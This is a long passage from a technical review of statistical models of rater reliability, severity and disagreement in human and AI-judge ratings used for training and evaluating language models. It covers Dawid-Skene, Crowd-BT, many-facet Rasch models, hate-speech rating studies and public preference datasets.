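Unlike a low slope (previous section), which mainly causes errors when two answers are close in quality, a low η causes errors even when one answer is much better. For a score difference of 2, a rater with a slope of 0.5 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and one with η = 0.9 does so 80% of the time. For a difference of 10, the figures are 99% and 90%.

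In a test of Crowd-BT, 624 people compared passages from 491 documents and said which was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs as experts had, compared with 68.2% for Bradley-Terry without rater reliabilities. Taking a majority vote on each pair first did worse, at 66.9%. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the raters were perfectly reliable.

They also simulated pools of different quality. When raters reported the true preference two thirds of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 87% of pairs correctly and plain Bradley-Terry 80%. When the average was one third, Crowd-BT got only 11% right, because it was initialized as if every rater were reliable and reversed nearly the whole ranking. Initializing it from each rater's results on five pairs with known answers raised the figure to 90%, so even a few known answers can be enough to show which group of raters is right.

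### Reliability in preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene algorithm almost unchanged to preference data. One of its datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of answers and 227 raters. Each rater has a matrix showing how likely they are to report "A better", "tie" or "B better" when each of those is the true label. The rater's reliability is the average of the three cells in which the reported label matches the true one. The researchers drop pairs whose most probable label is a tie and train an assistant on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

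They tested the assistants on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. With Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimisation, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Weighting pairs by agreement without estimating reliabilities gave only 35.8%, while using the inferred labels without the weighting gave 37.5%, so most of the gain came from the labels and the choice of pairs. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's result from 78.2% to 77.1%.

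The method labels 29% of the pairs in MultiPref as ties, up from 12% under a simple vote, and discards them. Huang and colleagues regard these as ambiguous cases that would confuse the assistant. Some could also be pairs on which two groups of raters firmly prefer different answers, since "tie" is the model's only label between preferring one answer and preferring the other. The benchmarks can't show whether that happened, because they measure an AI judge's approval, not whether any group of raters got what it wanted.

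Most reliabilities were between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs. Partial pooling would have pulled those estimates towards the average.

The method also helped on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each judgement's position in the record as if it were a rater. They found systematic differences between positions, but if many people's judgements share a position, the model can't have estimated how reliable each person is. Removing contested pairs may explain part of the improvement.

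Other methods don't model individual raters. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own probability w of reporting the true preference. That adds one unknown for each observation, so the data alone can't determine the answer. The method therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and uses a penalty to confine low values of w to the comparisons that don't fit. A minority's choices could then lose weight or count in reverse one by one, without anyone noticing that they came from the same people.

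*Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that raters can disagree legitimately, but argues that such disagreement has the same effect as noise on an algorithm that seeks a single set of preferences. It cites estimates that 20% to 40% of pairs in alignment datasets are noisy. How much of this noise a developer should correct depends on how many of those pairs contain mistakes rather than legitimate disagreement.

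### What a rater can be expected to know

A person's accuracy also varies with the question. Someone who can't check a claim about drug interactions may choose the more confident answer, even though they would prefer the correct one if they knew which it was. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choice is likely to match their true preference, given their knowledge and ability to judge. In its test, on a task where raters were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models put more value on features such as factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

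Unlike a single reliability score, this adjustment needn't penalise a rater for unusual preferences, because it estimates how far ignorance or bias separates a rater's choice from what that same person wants. But the developer must then estimate what the rater knew, and a wrong estimate would replace the rater's preference with the developer's guess. Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address this difficulty by modelling what evaluators believe the AI did. If a rater praises a program because they think it passed its tests, the praise shows that they value working programs, even if this one fails. Lang and Forré also characterise when a rater's values remain ambiguous despite such a model.

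### Where a single true label makes sense

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between raters who apply the developer's standard, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have the authority to decide. Checking raters by their agreement with each other suits the first role, as when they judge which answer best fits company policy, and the second when the question is factual. It is unsuitable when the aim is to learn what a population prefers or when the decision belongs to the raters.

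Dawid-Skene and its descendants are therefore well suited to comparisons with a checkable answer, such as which program runs or which summary gets a date right. They also need several raters for the same pair, or at least comparisons that overlap, and most raters must do better than chance. Hosseini and colleagues show how strictly that last condition applies to their signed slopes. Their method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three reversers.

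Even under good conditions, the gain depends on how many raters are careless. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, and could check the results against the people's real ages. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and both Crowd-BT and the researchers' own model with signed slopes got 79.2%. The data collectors had already removed raters who failed on obvious pairs. The researchers then added artificial raters, up to 44% of the pool, who clicked at random, always chose the same side or reversed the right answer. The plain model's ranking became substantially less accurate, while the models with a term for each rater lost much less accuracy.

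## Item response models: severity, scale use and misfit

The Dawid-Skene model counts every departure from the inferred label as an error. Item response models, which come from educational testing, allow a rater to be consistently strict without being wrong. This is closer to how forecasters treat pollsters, adjusting for each one's consistent lean. These models are mainly useful for ratings on a scale, because when a rater chooses between two answers, severity affects both equally and cancels out.

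### From exam questions to raters

Two students' marks aren't comparable if one of them had harder questions. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that corrects for this by estimating an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. The probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two, as Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with ability and difficulty in place of the scores of two answers.

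Essays and spoken exams also involve an examiner, who may be strict or generous. In the late 1980s John Linacre extended the model to include examiners, and the result is called the many-facet Rasch model. When people rate AI answers, the answer takes the student's place and the criteria, such as accuracy or coherence, take the place of the exam questions. The model describes the odds of each rating category against the one below it:

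log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = q(a) − κ(i) − ρ(j) − τ(k)

Here q(a) is the quality of answer a, κ(i) is the difficulty of scoring well on criterion i, and ρ(j) is rater j's severity. The threshold τ(k) is high if raters are reluctant to move from category k − 1 up to category k.

Severity is a house effect on the logit scale, with the sign reversed because severe raters give lower ratings. As with house effects, ratings alone can't determine the overall level, so analysts usually set the average severity to zero.

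The logit scale matters because a rater's severity changes scores less near the ends of the rating scale. Suppose raters use four categories, from 1 for "poor" to 4 for "excellent", with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 logits. A rater who is one logit more severe than average gives a middling answer 1.8 on average, while a typical rater gives it 2.5. The severe rater gives a good answer 3.2 instead of 3.7, and a weak one 1.1 instead of 1.3. Adding 0.7 points to all of the severe rater's scores would correct those for middling answers but overcorrect the others.

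### Keeping to the middle of the scale

Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a habit that psychometricians call centrality. The model can represent it by giving each rater their own thresholds. A rater whose first threshold is very low and whose last is very high will rarely choose "poor" or "excellent". The standard deviation of a rater's thresholds therefore measures centrality, with a larger value indicating a stronger tendency to choose the middle categories.

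Raters can also differ in slope, which psychometricians call discrimination. The Rasch model gives every rater the same slope. A model with slopes multiplies the whole right-hand side of the formula by b(j), the slope of rater j. The table compares four raters on the four-point scale for a good answer, where quality minus difficulty is 2, and a weak one, where it is −2.

| Rater | Average rating of the good answer | Average rating of the weak answer | Chance of rating the good answer "poor" |
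| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.2% |
| Severity 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2% |
| Central (thresholds −3, 0, 3) | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Slope 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9% |

The central rater and the rater with a low slope have similar averages, and both make good and weak answers look more alike than they are. But the central rater is predictable and almost never calls a good answer poor, while the low-slope rater does so about one time in eleven. An analyst needs the full distribution of a rater's scores to tell the two apart.

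### The re-analysis of OpenAI's summarization ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI collected in an early study of RLHF. Fifteen trained raters gave summaries of 639 news articles scores from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, producing 6,312 ratings. The summaries came from 19 systems, two of which were reference points: summaries written by people and the first three sentences of the article.

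The raters agreed only moderately, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa understates their agreement because most scores were near the top of the scale. For accuracy, two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. In the model, three raters were mostly lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept strongly to the middle of the scale.

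The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. By raw average, the best AI summaries came from T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on news summaries, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had scored well only because their raters were lenient.

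The design of the study makes that explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a lenient rater would have raised every system's scores and left the ranking much the same. Part of the change also appeared without any adjustment for raters. The larger of the two models trained on human feedback moved from third place to second in an intermediate analysis that converted the ratings to a logit scale but had no terms for raters.

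A more serious problem is that the researchers fitted the model to each system separately. Suppose two systems are equally good, with a quality of 0, but raters with severities of 1 and 2 judge system A, and raters with severities of −1 and −2 judge system B. If each fit sets its own average severity to zero, as is usual, both groups of raters get severities of −0.5 and 0.5. System A then gets a quality of −1.5 and system B gets 1.5. The adjustment was meant to remove the difference between the two groups of raters, but it removes only the differences within each group. Comparing systems requires a link between the 19 scales, and the paper doesn't describe one.

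The separate fits also had little information about severity. Only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters, an average of about 20 per system. When nobody else has scored a rater's summaries, low scores could mean a severe rater or poor summaries, and the model can separate the two only under the assumption that each rater got a similar mix of good and poor summaries. The researchers tried a joint model with a term for each system, which would have put all the systems on one scale, but they could not estimate its parameters from the data. With denser data, Cong and colleagues were able to fit a single model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems.

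Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and they don't report whether the change in ranking is larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli (2026) ran a similar check in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ranking twelve AI essay graders by how well they agreed with human marks, before and after removing their severity. The largest reversal between two graders was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The findings about individual raters in the summarization data are better supported than the new ranking because each fit compares raters with one another. Rater 10 looked unusual in many of the fits, although some of them used few ratings.

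### The Berkeley hate-speech scale

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) planned their data collection around the model. They hired 11,143 online workers in the United States to judge 26 social media comments each, answering up to ten questions per comment. The questions ranged from whether the comment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The questions' estimated difficulties ran from −2.6 to 3.1, because a comment has to be far more hateful for raters to say it calls for genocide than to say it is negative. Six of each rater's comments came from a shared set, and four raters judged each of the others. This overlap connected all the raters to one another.

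The estimated severities had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that 94% of their variance comes from real differences between raters. Reliability is the same quantity as the weight T/(T + V) used for pollsters, so partial pooling would change a typical rater's severity very little. Ten questions per comment provide up to 260 ratings from each person, which allows this precision with 26 comments, normally too few.

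Higher ratings in this corpus mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful. Kennedy and colleagues describe severity as a rater's perspective, and they expect two people with different severities to give the same comment different ratings. They still need each rater to interpret the questions consistently, because otherwise a single number can't describe that rater's severity.

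### Severity that depends on the subject

A rater may be strict about insults to one group and relaxed about insults to another. This is a tilt whose feature is the subject. Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning and model it by adding a term β(j, m) for rater j and subject m.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) uses an early version, fitting a separate Rasch model to ratings of texts about each of eight social groups, so that each rater gets eight scores. In an exam, these scores would measure ability, but the paper assumes no correct answers and calls each score a tendency to see hate.

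Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used the Berkeley corpus to test whether these tendencies depend on who the rater is. They estimated each rater's severity twice, once from comments about Black people and once from comments about white people, and compared the results for 4,276 raters who had judged both. The typical Black rater's odds of choosing the next more hateful category were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for comments about white people. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Liberals and conservatives also differed clearly, but raters with different incomes or education levels did not.

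The difference between the two groups of raters is more reliable than either group's figure alone, because the model can count harshness that all raters share as hatefulness in the comments. The results also provide little information about individuals, because raters varied widely within both groups and the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero for most people.

Sachdeva and colleagues describe these as differences in sensitivity rather than "bias", because "bias" implies a correct rating, which doesn't exist here. They suggest that, where necessary, developers should train raters from the majority to match the sensitivity of raters from the targeted group. An analyst who set every β to zero would instead predict the ratings of someone with the pool's average sensitivity, which depends mostly on the majority. The two approaches would start from the same estimates but use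 different reference points, and the model doesn't determine which is right.

### Nine language models on a human scale

The same scale can show how AI judges differ from people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the ten questions. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, so that the models' severities were on the human scale. They used the public release of the corpus, which contains ratings from 7,912 of the original workers, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*.

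All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they called comments hateful more readily. Severity was −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the next more hateful category are about 2.1 times those of a rater with zero severity. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

A single severity score for each rater hides opposite tendencies on different questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol let severity vary by question, every model was more likely to label a comment "hate speech" than its overall severity implied, but the models were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment described violent acts against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of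 models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the questions about extreme content more literally. After a correction for overall severity alone, the models' "hate speech" ratings would be too high and their "genocide" ratings too low.

Severity also depended on the group a comment was about. The researchers estimated an effect for each pairing of nine models with 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 effects were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to see hate in comments about Muslims than their overall severity implied, and most were less likely to see it in comments about gay people. These effects are relative to the human scale, so they don't show whether the models or the people judged such comments more accurately.

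Reversing the order of the questions also made the four least capable models significantly more severe. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful category fell by nearly half. This effect is easier to call an error than a disagreement over what counts as genocidal would be, because the order of the questions should not affect a judgement.

### Misfit: change the data or change the model

In the summaries that Cong and colleagues studied, the model's predictions of human ratings were typically off by 0.9 points on a five-point scale, even after accounting for raters' severity. People's ratings departed from the model most often on coherence, while AI judges' ratings did so most often on whether a summary was consistent with its source.

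Psychometricians disagree about what to do when ratings don't fit a model. Those in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the model. They treat misfit as a sign of a careless rater, a badly worded question or a concept that combines several things, and try to fix the cause. Other item response modellers add parameters until the model describes how people actually rate.

Rasch models give all raters the same slope, so the stricter of two raters is stricter on every answer, and the comparison between two answers doesn't depend on who judged them. This fails when slopes differ. For example, two raters could both have zero severity but have slopes of 1 and 0.5. For an answer two units above a threshold, their log-odds of rating it above the threshold are 2 and 1, so the second rater is stricter. For an answer two units below, the log-odds are −2 and −1, so the second rater is more lenient.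 *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), the first version of Kennedy and colleagues' paper, gives this failure as the reason for rejecting models with differing slopes. A scale built with equal slopes can keep its meaning when researchers later add raters and questions.

Kennedy and colleagues therefore merged answer categories that raters had not used consistently, and reduced the genocide question from five possible answers to two. They also removed raters, partly based on infit, a statistic that divides a rater's squared deviations from the model's predictions by the amount expected under the model. A value of 1 is normal, and a higher value means that the rater is less predictable than the model implies. They excluded raters with an infit above 1.9 or below 0.37, and raters who said that fewer than a fifth of their comments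 mentioned an identity group. These rules removed 24% of the raters. After further checks, 7,619 of the original 11,143 remained.

Suppose a rater answers yes-or-no questions, and the model gives a "yes" a probability of 88% on half of them and 12% on the other half. Someone who clicks at random has an expected infit of 3.8, so the cutoff of 1.9 is almost certain to remove them. The cutoff usually spares an attentive rater who is one unit stricter than average about comments on one group and one unit more lenient about comments on another. With equal numbers of each kind of question for both groups, this rater's expected infit is only 1.3. Analysts therefore have to test for differential rater functioning separately, because good infit values are no evidence that it is absent.

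One of the further checks, which excluded raters with extreme severities, is harder to defend. The model is meant to allow for severity, and these raters may have been perfectly consistent. In a hate speech corpus, they could be the people who object to the most or the least content.

In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that all raters are equally consistent. They give each rater a slope, a set of thresholds, a severity on each criterion and a separate deviation for every person or object that rater judges. The variance of a rater's deviations measures how much their severity changes from one case to the next.

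Such a model keeps people whom a Rasch analyst might remove, but it needs far more data. Mignemi and colleagues recommend treating raters as draws from a common population, as partial pooling does, only when there are many of them. For a panel of about five, they advise a separate prior for each rater. The model also classes a rater's deviation on a particular case as "systematic bias" and excludes it from the estimated quality. If a rater scored an answer highly because it respected a value that few others share, the model would treat this the same way as favouritism. It therefore keeps the rater but may discount the judgements in which they differ from the others.

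### Severity that changes over time

The models so far assume that a rater is equally severe from the first answer to the last, just as Jackman assumed that pollsters kept their methods throughout the campaign. A 2022 model by Uto, which Mignemi and colleagues cite, lets severity drift. Mignemi and colleagues' own model adds two other kinds of change. A rater's slope can rise or fall gradually, for example as the rater learns the task or gets tired. The rating of one case can also depend on the quality of the case before it, as when an examiner grades an essay more harshly after reading a brilliant one. Estimating either effect requires a record of the order in which each rater worked.

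An AI judge's severity can change abruptly when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli had twelve AI judges mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation stays the same when a judge adds the same number of points to every essay, so it doesn't measure differences in severity. All five version changes tested shifted severity, one of them by 133 points. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken that shift for a decline in its students' writing. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

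## The same disagreement under the three models

House effect models, Dawid-Skene and item response models can lead to different conclusions about the same rater. Suppose four raters all give each of six conversations a harm score of 60 out of 100, and three of the conversations are about politics. A fifth rater's scores average 40, which could happen in two ways.

| | Three political conversations | Three other conversations | Average |
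| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the other four raters | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fifth rater, case 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fifth rater, case 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |

In case 1, the rater scores everything somewhat lower than the others do. In case 2, he agrees with them except about politics, where he disagrees strongly. Case 2 is a tilt whose feature is the subject of the conversation.

### One constant for each rater

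A house effect model with one constant per rater compares averages, so it estimates −20 in both cases. Adding 20 points to his scores fixes case 1, because all his 40s become 60s. In case 2, his political scores rise to 40, which is still 20 too low, and his other scores rise to 80, 20 too high. His scores in case 2 are still a total of 120 points away from the others', but half of that disagreement is now on conversations where everybody had agreed.

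Partial pooling only makes the correction smaller. With the variances Raj estimated for PRISM, a model would keep 56% of a rater's deviation after six scores, so the estimate would be −11 in both cases.

FiftyPlusOne's rule, which keeps n/(n + 20) of a pollster's extra lean in a particular contest, wouldn't help much either. With three political conversations, it would keep 13% of the fifth rater's extra deviation on politics, or less than three of the 20 points. Keeping so little suits polling firms, but raters may well have political opinions that don't affect how they judge a recipe.

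### One true label and a cut

Dawid-Skene needs labels, so an analyst first has to turn the scores into "harmful" and "harmless". With a cut at 50, the other four raters call every conversation harmful, and the model infers that they are right. The fifth rater is then wrong six times in case 1 and three times in case 2. A difference of 20 points on everything costs him more than a difference of 40 points on half the conversations, because the model sees only which side of the cut a score is on. Other cuts give other verdicts:

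| Cut between harmless and harmful | Errors in case 1 | Errors in case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 |

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *STABLEVAL*. They reduced a five-point abuse scale to three levels before fitting a Dawid-Skene-type model, and they acknowledge that other reductions could change their results.

Using five labels of 20 points each instead of a yes-or-no label would help. The rater in case 1 would always choose "40 to 59" where the others choose "60 to 79", so his confusion matrix could record this habit, and his labels would be as informative as anybody else's. But a five-label matrix has 20 free entries instead of two, and six conversations are too few to determine them.

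In a larger set of conversations, the rater in case 1 would disagree with the others only about conversations they score between 50 and 70, but plain Dawid-Skene gives him the same chance of error on every harmful conversation, however close it is to the cut. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) removes this restriction by borrowing three properties of exam questions: how difficult an item is, how sharply it separates good raters from bad ones, and how easily a rater can guess the answer. Dawid-Skene is the special case in which all items are equally difficult and separate raters equally sharply, and nobody guesses.

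Dawid-Skene predicted too many evenly split votes, both for five dentists' readings of about 4,000 X-rays and for online workers' judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. The best predictions came from a model with difficulty and sharpness that also kept separate error rates for the two true labels.

### Severity and an interaction

An item response model explains case 1 by the rater's severity. Severity here means scoring lower than others, so he counts as severe even though most people would call him lenient about harm. In case 2, an item response model whose only rater parameter is severity makes the same mistake as the house effect model. Its advantage is that analysts who use these models routinely examine what the model fails to explain.

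They might still miss it if they rely on infit, the statistic for unpredictable raters. To keep the arithmetic in points, suppose that single scores have a standard deviation of 23.5 points, as in PRISM. After the adjustment for severity, the fifth rater's scores in case 2 are all 20 points off, so his infit is 20²/23.5² = 0.72. A value below 1 would make him look more predictable than expected, and Kennedy and colleagues excluded raters whose infit was above 1.9.

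A direct test for an interaction between rater and subject works better. His political scores deviate from the others' by 40 points more than his remaining scores do. If the other raters' average is exact, this gap has a standard error of 23.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 19.2 points, so it is about 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce such a gap for one rater in 27, or about 50 of the 1,394 raters Raj analysed. With 30 conversations of each kind, the same gap would be 6.6 standard errors and hard to attribute to chance. Interactions can be common, as in Sachdeva and Boudol's tests of nine language models, where 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question had a significant one.

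The interaction does not determine how severe the fifth rater is in general. An analyst can say that he scores 20 points low in general, with 20 points more severity on politics and 20 less elsewhere, or that he scores 40 points low on politics and is otherwise not severe. Both descriptions predict the same scores, but only the first would lead a developer to expect low scores from him on a new subject. Neither shows whether he thinks the other raters overreact to politics or has read an instruction differently.

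### The three families compared

The table describes each family in its usual form.

| | House effect model | Dawid-Skene | Item response model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A level on a scale that all raters share | One true label for each item | A position on a continuous scale for each item |
| Rater parameter | A constant | A confusion matrix | Severity, sometimes with a slope, thresholds or interactions |
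| Leftover disagreement | Noise | Errors, which reduce the rater's influence | Misfit, which leads the analyst to change the data or add a term |
| How it fixes the zero or direction | An outside result, or the assumption that house effects average zero | The assumption that most raters beat chance | Average severity of zero, or values from earlier ratings |
| Data needed | Several raters measuring the same thing | Several raters per item, and many items per rater for every true label | Overlap that links all raters, and several items on each subject for interactions |
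| Verdict on case 1 | −20 | Six errors with a cut at 50 | Severe |
| Verdict on case 2 | −20 | Three errors with a cut at 50 | Misfit or an interaction |

The three models overlap. A house effect model with a separate constant for political conversations would also describe case 2 correctly, so the rater terms an analyst includes can matter more than which of the three models they choose.

The choice of zero changes the house effects and the corrected scores. If the other four raters are the reference point, the fifth rater's house effect is −20. If house effects must sum to zero over all five raters, the fifth rater is at −16 and the others are each at +4. The gap is 20 points either way, but the corrected scores in case 1 are all 56 under the second choice instead of 60.

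Sachdeva and Boudol met a similar problem when they calibrated a separate hate speech scale for the language models. To compare it with the human scale, they had to shift one scale so that the question about a comment's sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The two scales ranked comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92, but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale.

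### Why each rater needs an identifier

All three families of models require a persistent identifier that shows which judgements came from the same person. Without one, the fifth rater's scores in case 1 are six unrelated low scores, and nobody can estimate a constant, a confusion matrix or a severity from them.

Ignoring identity also makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose five raters score 100 conversations, and raters' severities have a standard deviation of 10.8 points, again as in PRISM. If all 500 scores came from different people, the standard error of the average score for these conversations would be

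√((10.8² + 23.5²)/500) = 1.2 points

But only five people took part, so their severities average out over five people and not over 500:

√(10.8²/5 + 23.5²/500) = 4.9 points

If the same five people scored another thousand conversations, this would fall only to 4.8. The calculation is for an average score. If the same five people scored two assistants, their severities would cancel in the comparison, though their tilts might not.

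In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues measured the effect on real ratings. They simulated two AI models using DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. One model reproduced the ratings of people drawn from the pool, and the other did the same but with 30% of its responses randomly altered. They then checked how many human ratings a test needs to show that the unaltered model is better. They compared using the same set of raters for all conversations with drawing raters again for each conversation, which discards the information about which ratings came from the same person.

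With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the test gave a p-value of 0.045 when it kept track of raters and 0.019 when it didn't. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. When the researchers altered only 20% of the responses, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result without tracking raters, but even 50,000, the largest number they tried, were not enough with tracking.

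The second dataset was a collection of social media comments that raters had judged for toxicity in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough on seven of eight measures. When it kept each batch's raters together, four of those seven measures needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. The exact figures depend on resampling a limited number of people, but keeping raters together increased the number of ratings needed in both datasets.

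Tracking raters also changed the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings among conversations. With 1,000 ratings of the DICES conversations and a measure that compares the full distribution of labels, the best design had 100 raters per conversation, compared with 40 when the simulation ignored rater identity. Developers typically collect three to five ratings per conversation.

### Overlap and variety

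Identifiers don't help much if different groups of raters never judge the same items. Suppose one group scores one set of conversations and another group scores a different set. If the first set gets higher scores, its conversations could be more harmful, or its raters could just tend to give higher scores. Having five raters for every conversation doesn't resolve this. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend three to five ratings for each output and overlap between the groups.

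A chain of shared items is enough to link two raters in principle, but the estimate is poor when the chain has few items. If two raters share six conversations and single scores have a standard deviation of 23.5 points, the difference between their severities has a standard error of 13.6 points. With 50 shared conversations, the standard error is 4.7 points. The Berkeley hate-speech corpus avoids this problem because more than 200 people rated each of its 70 core comments.

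Raters must also see items that differ in the feature they disagree about. If all six conversations had been political, the fifth rater in case 2 would have given every one a 20 and looked like a rater with a constant of −40. In preference data, the two answers in a pair have to differ in that feature. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but their choices can't reveal this if the model offers only secular replies.

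They found that such gaps are common. They used 21 language models to generate sets of four answers to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion. When they instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60% of the sets contained such an answer.

### Which public datasets qualify

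Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Many raters judged a large number of conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers. No other public preference dataset comes as close to meeting the requirements. The table compares it with other datasets that researchers use to study disagreement.

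| Dataset | Judgements | Identifies raters | Raters per item | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community Alignment | Comparisons | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 sets of answers | Dense overlap on only part of the data |
| MultiPref | Comparisons | Yes | Several | Some raters judged very few pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Scores | No | 3 to 5 | No way to follow a rater across items |
| PRISM | Scores | Yes | Almost always 1 | Hardly any overlap |
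| PluriHarms | Scores | Yes | 100 | 150 prompts and no model answers |
| DICES-350 | Safety labels | Yes | 123 | 350 conversations, judged only for safety |

HelpSteer2 shows why the number of raters per item is a poor guide on its own. The dataset has three to five judgements per pair, which Zhang and colleagues could use to find contested pairs when they studied the causes of disagreement, but nobody can tell from those judgements whether the same person dissented each time.

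The datasets with the densest overlap between raters are small, and none of the larger ones has all three of scores for model answers, identified raters and dense overlap. Community Alignment and MultiPref are suitable for estimating tilts because they contain comparisons, in which a rater's severity cancels. A developer who wants to correct for severity in scores of model answers would probably have to collect new data.

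### Benchmarks of annotation models

*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) is the standard comparison of models for labelled data. It compares six models and majority vote on four language datasets with expert answers, three of which Hovy and colleagues had already used for MACE. The methods again hardly differed on word meanings and the order of events. They did differ on whether one sentence follows from another, and on the fourth dataset, Phrase Detectives, from an online game in which players mark what a phrase refers to.

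| Method | Sentence inference | Phrase Detectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| Same error rates for all raters | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | not fitted |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Dawid-Skene | 92% | 94% |
| Dawid-Skene with partial pooling | 93% | 89% |
| Partial pooling with item difficulty | 93% | not fitted |

Models that treat raters as individuals did best on both. The Phrase Detectives data were too sparse for the models that include item difficulty, since half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer.

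Partial pooling scored five points lower than plain Dawid-Skene on that dataset. Paun and colleagues explain that a few skilled players had supplied most of the labels, alongside many much weaker players. The model assumed a single population spread around one average. They suggest a prior with more than one peak. A pool of raters with two camps of opinion would break the same assumption. Plain Dawid-Skene has the opposite weakness of fitting small datasets too closely. On the word-meaning data, it was the worst of the six models at predicting unseen labels.

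Later work has not produced a clear successor to Dawid-Skene. According to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023), earlier benchmarks found that two widely used alternatives, ZenCrowd and GLAD, did not consistently beat it on simple labelling tasks. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter got better results when they included item difficulty, as GLAD does. But they measured how well a model predicts raters' votes, and a model can predict votes better without choosing better labels.

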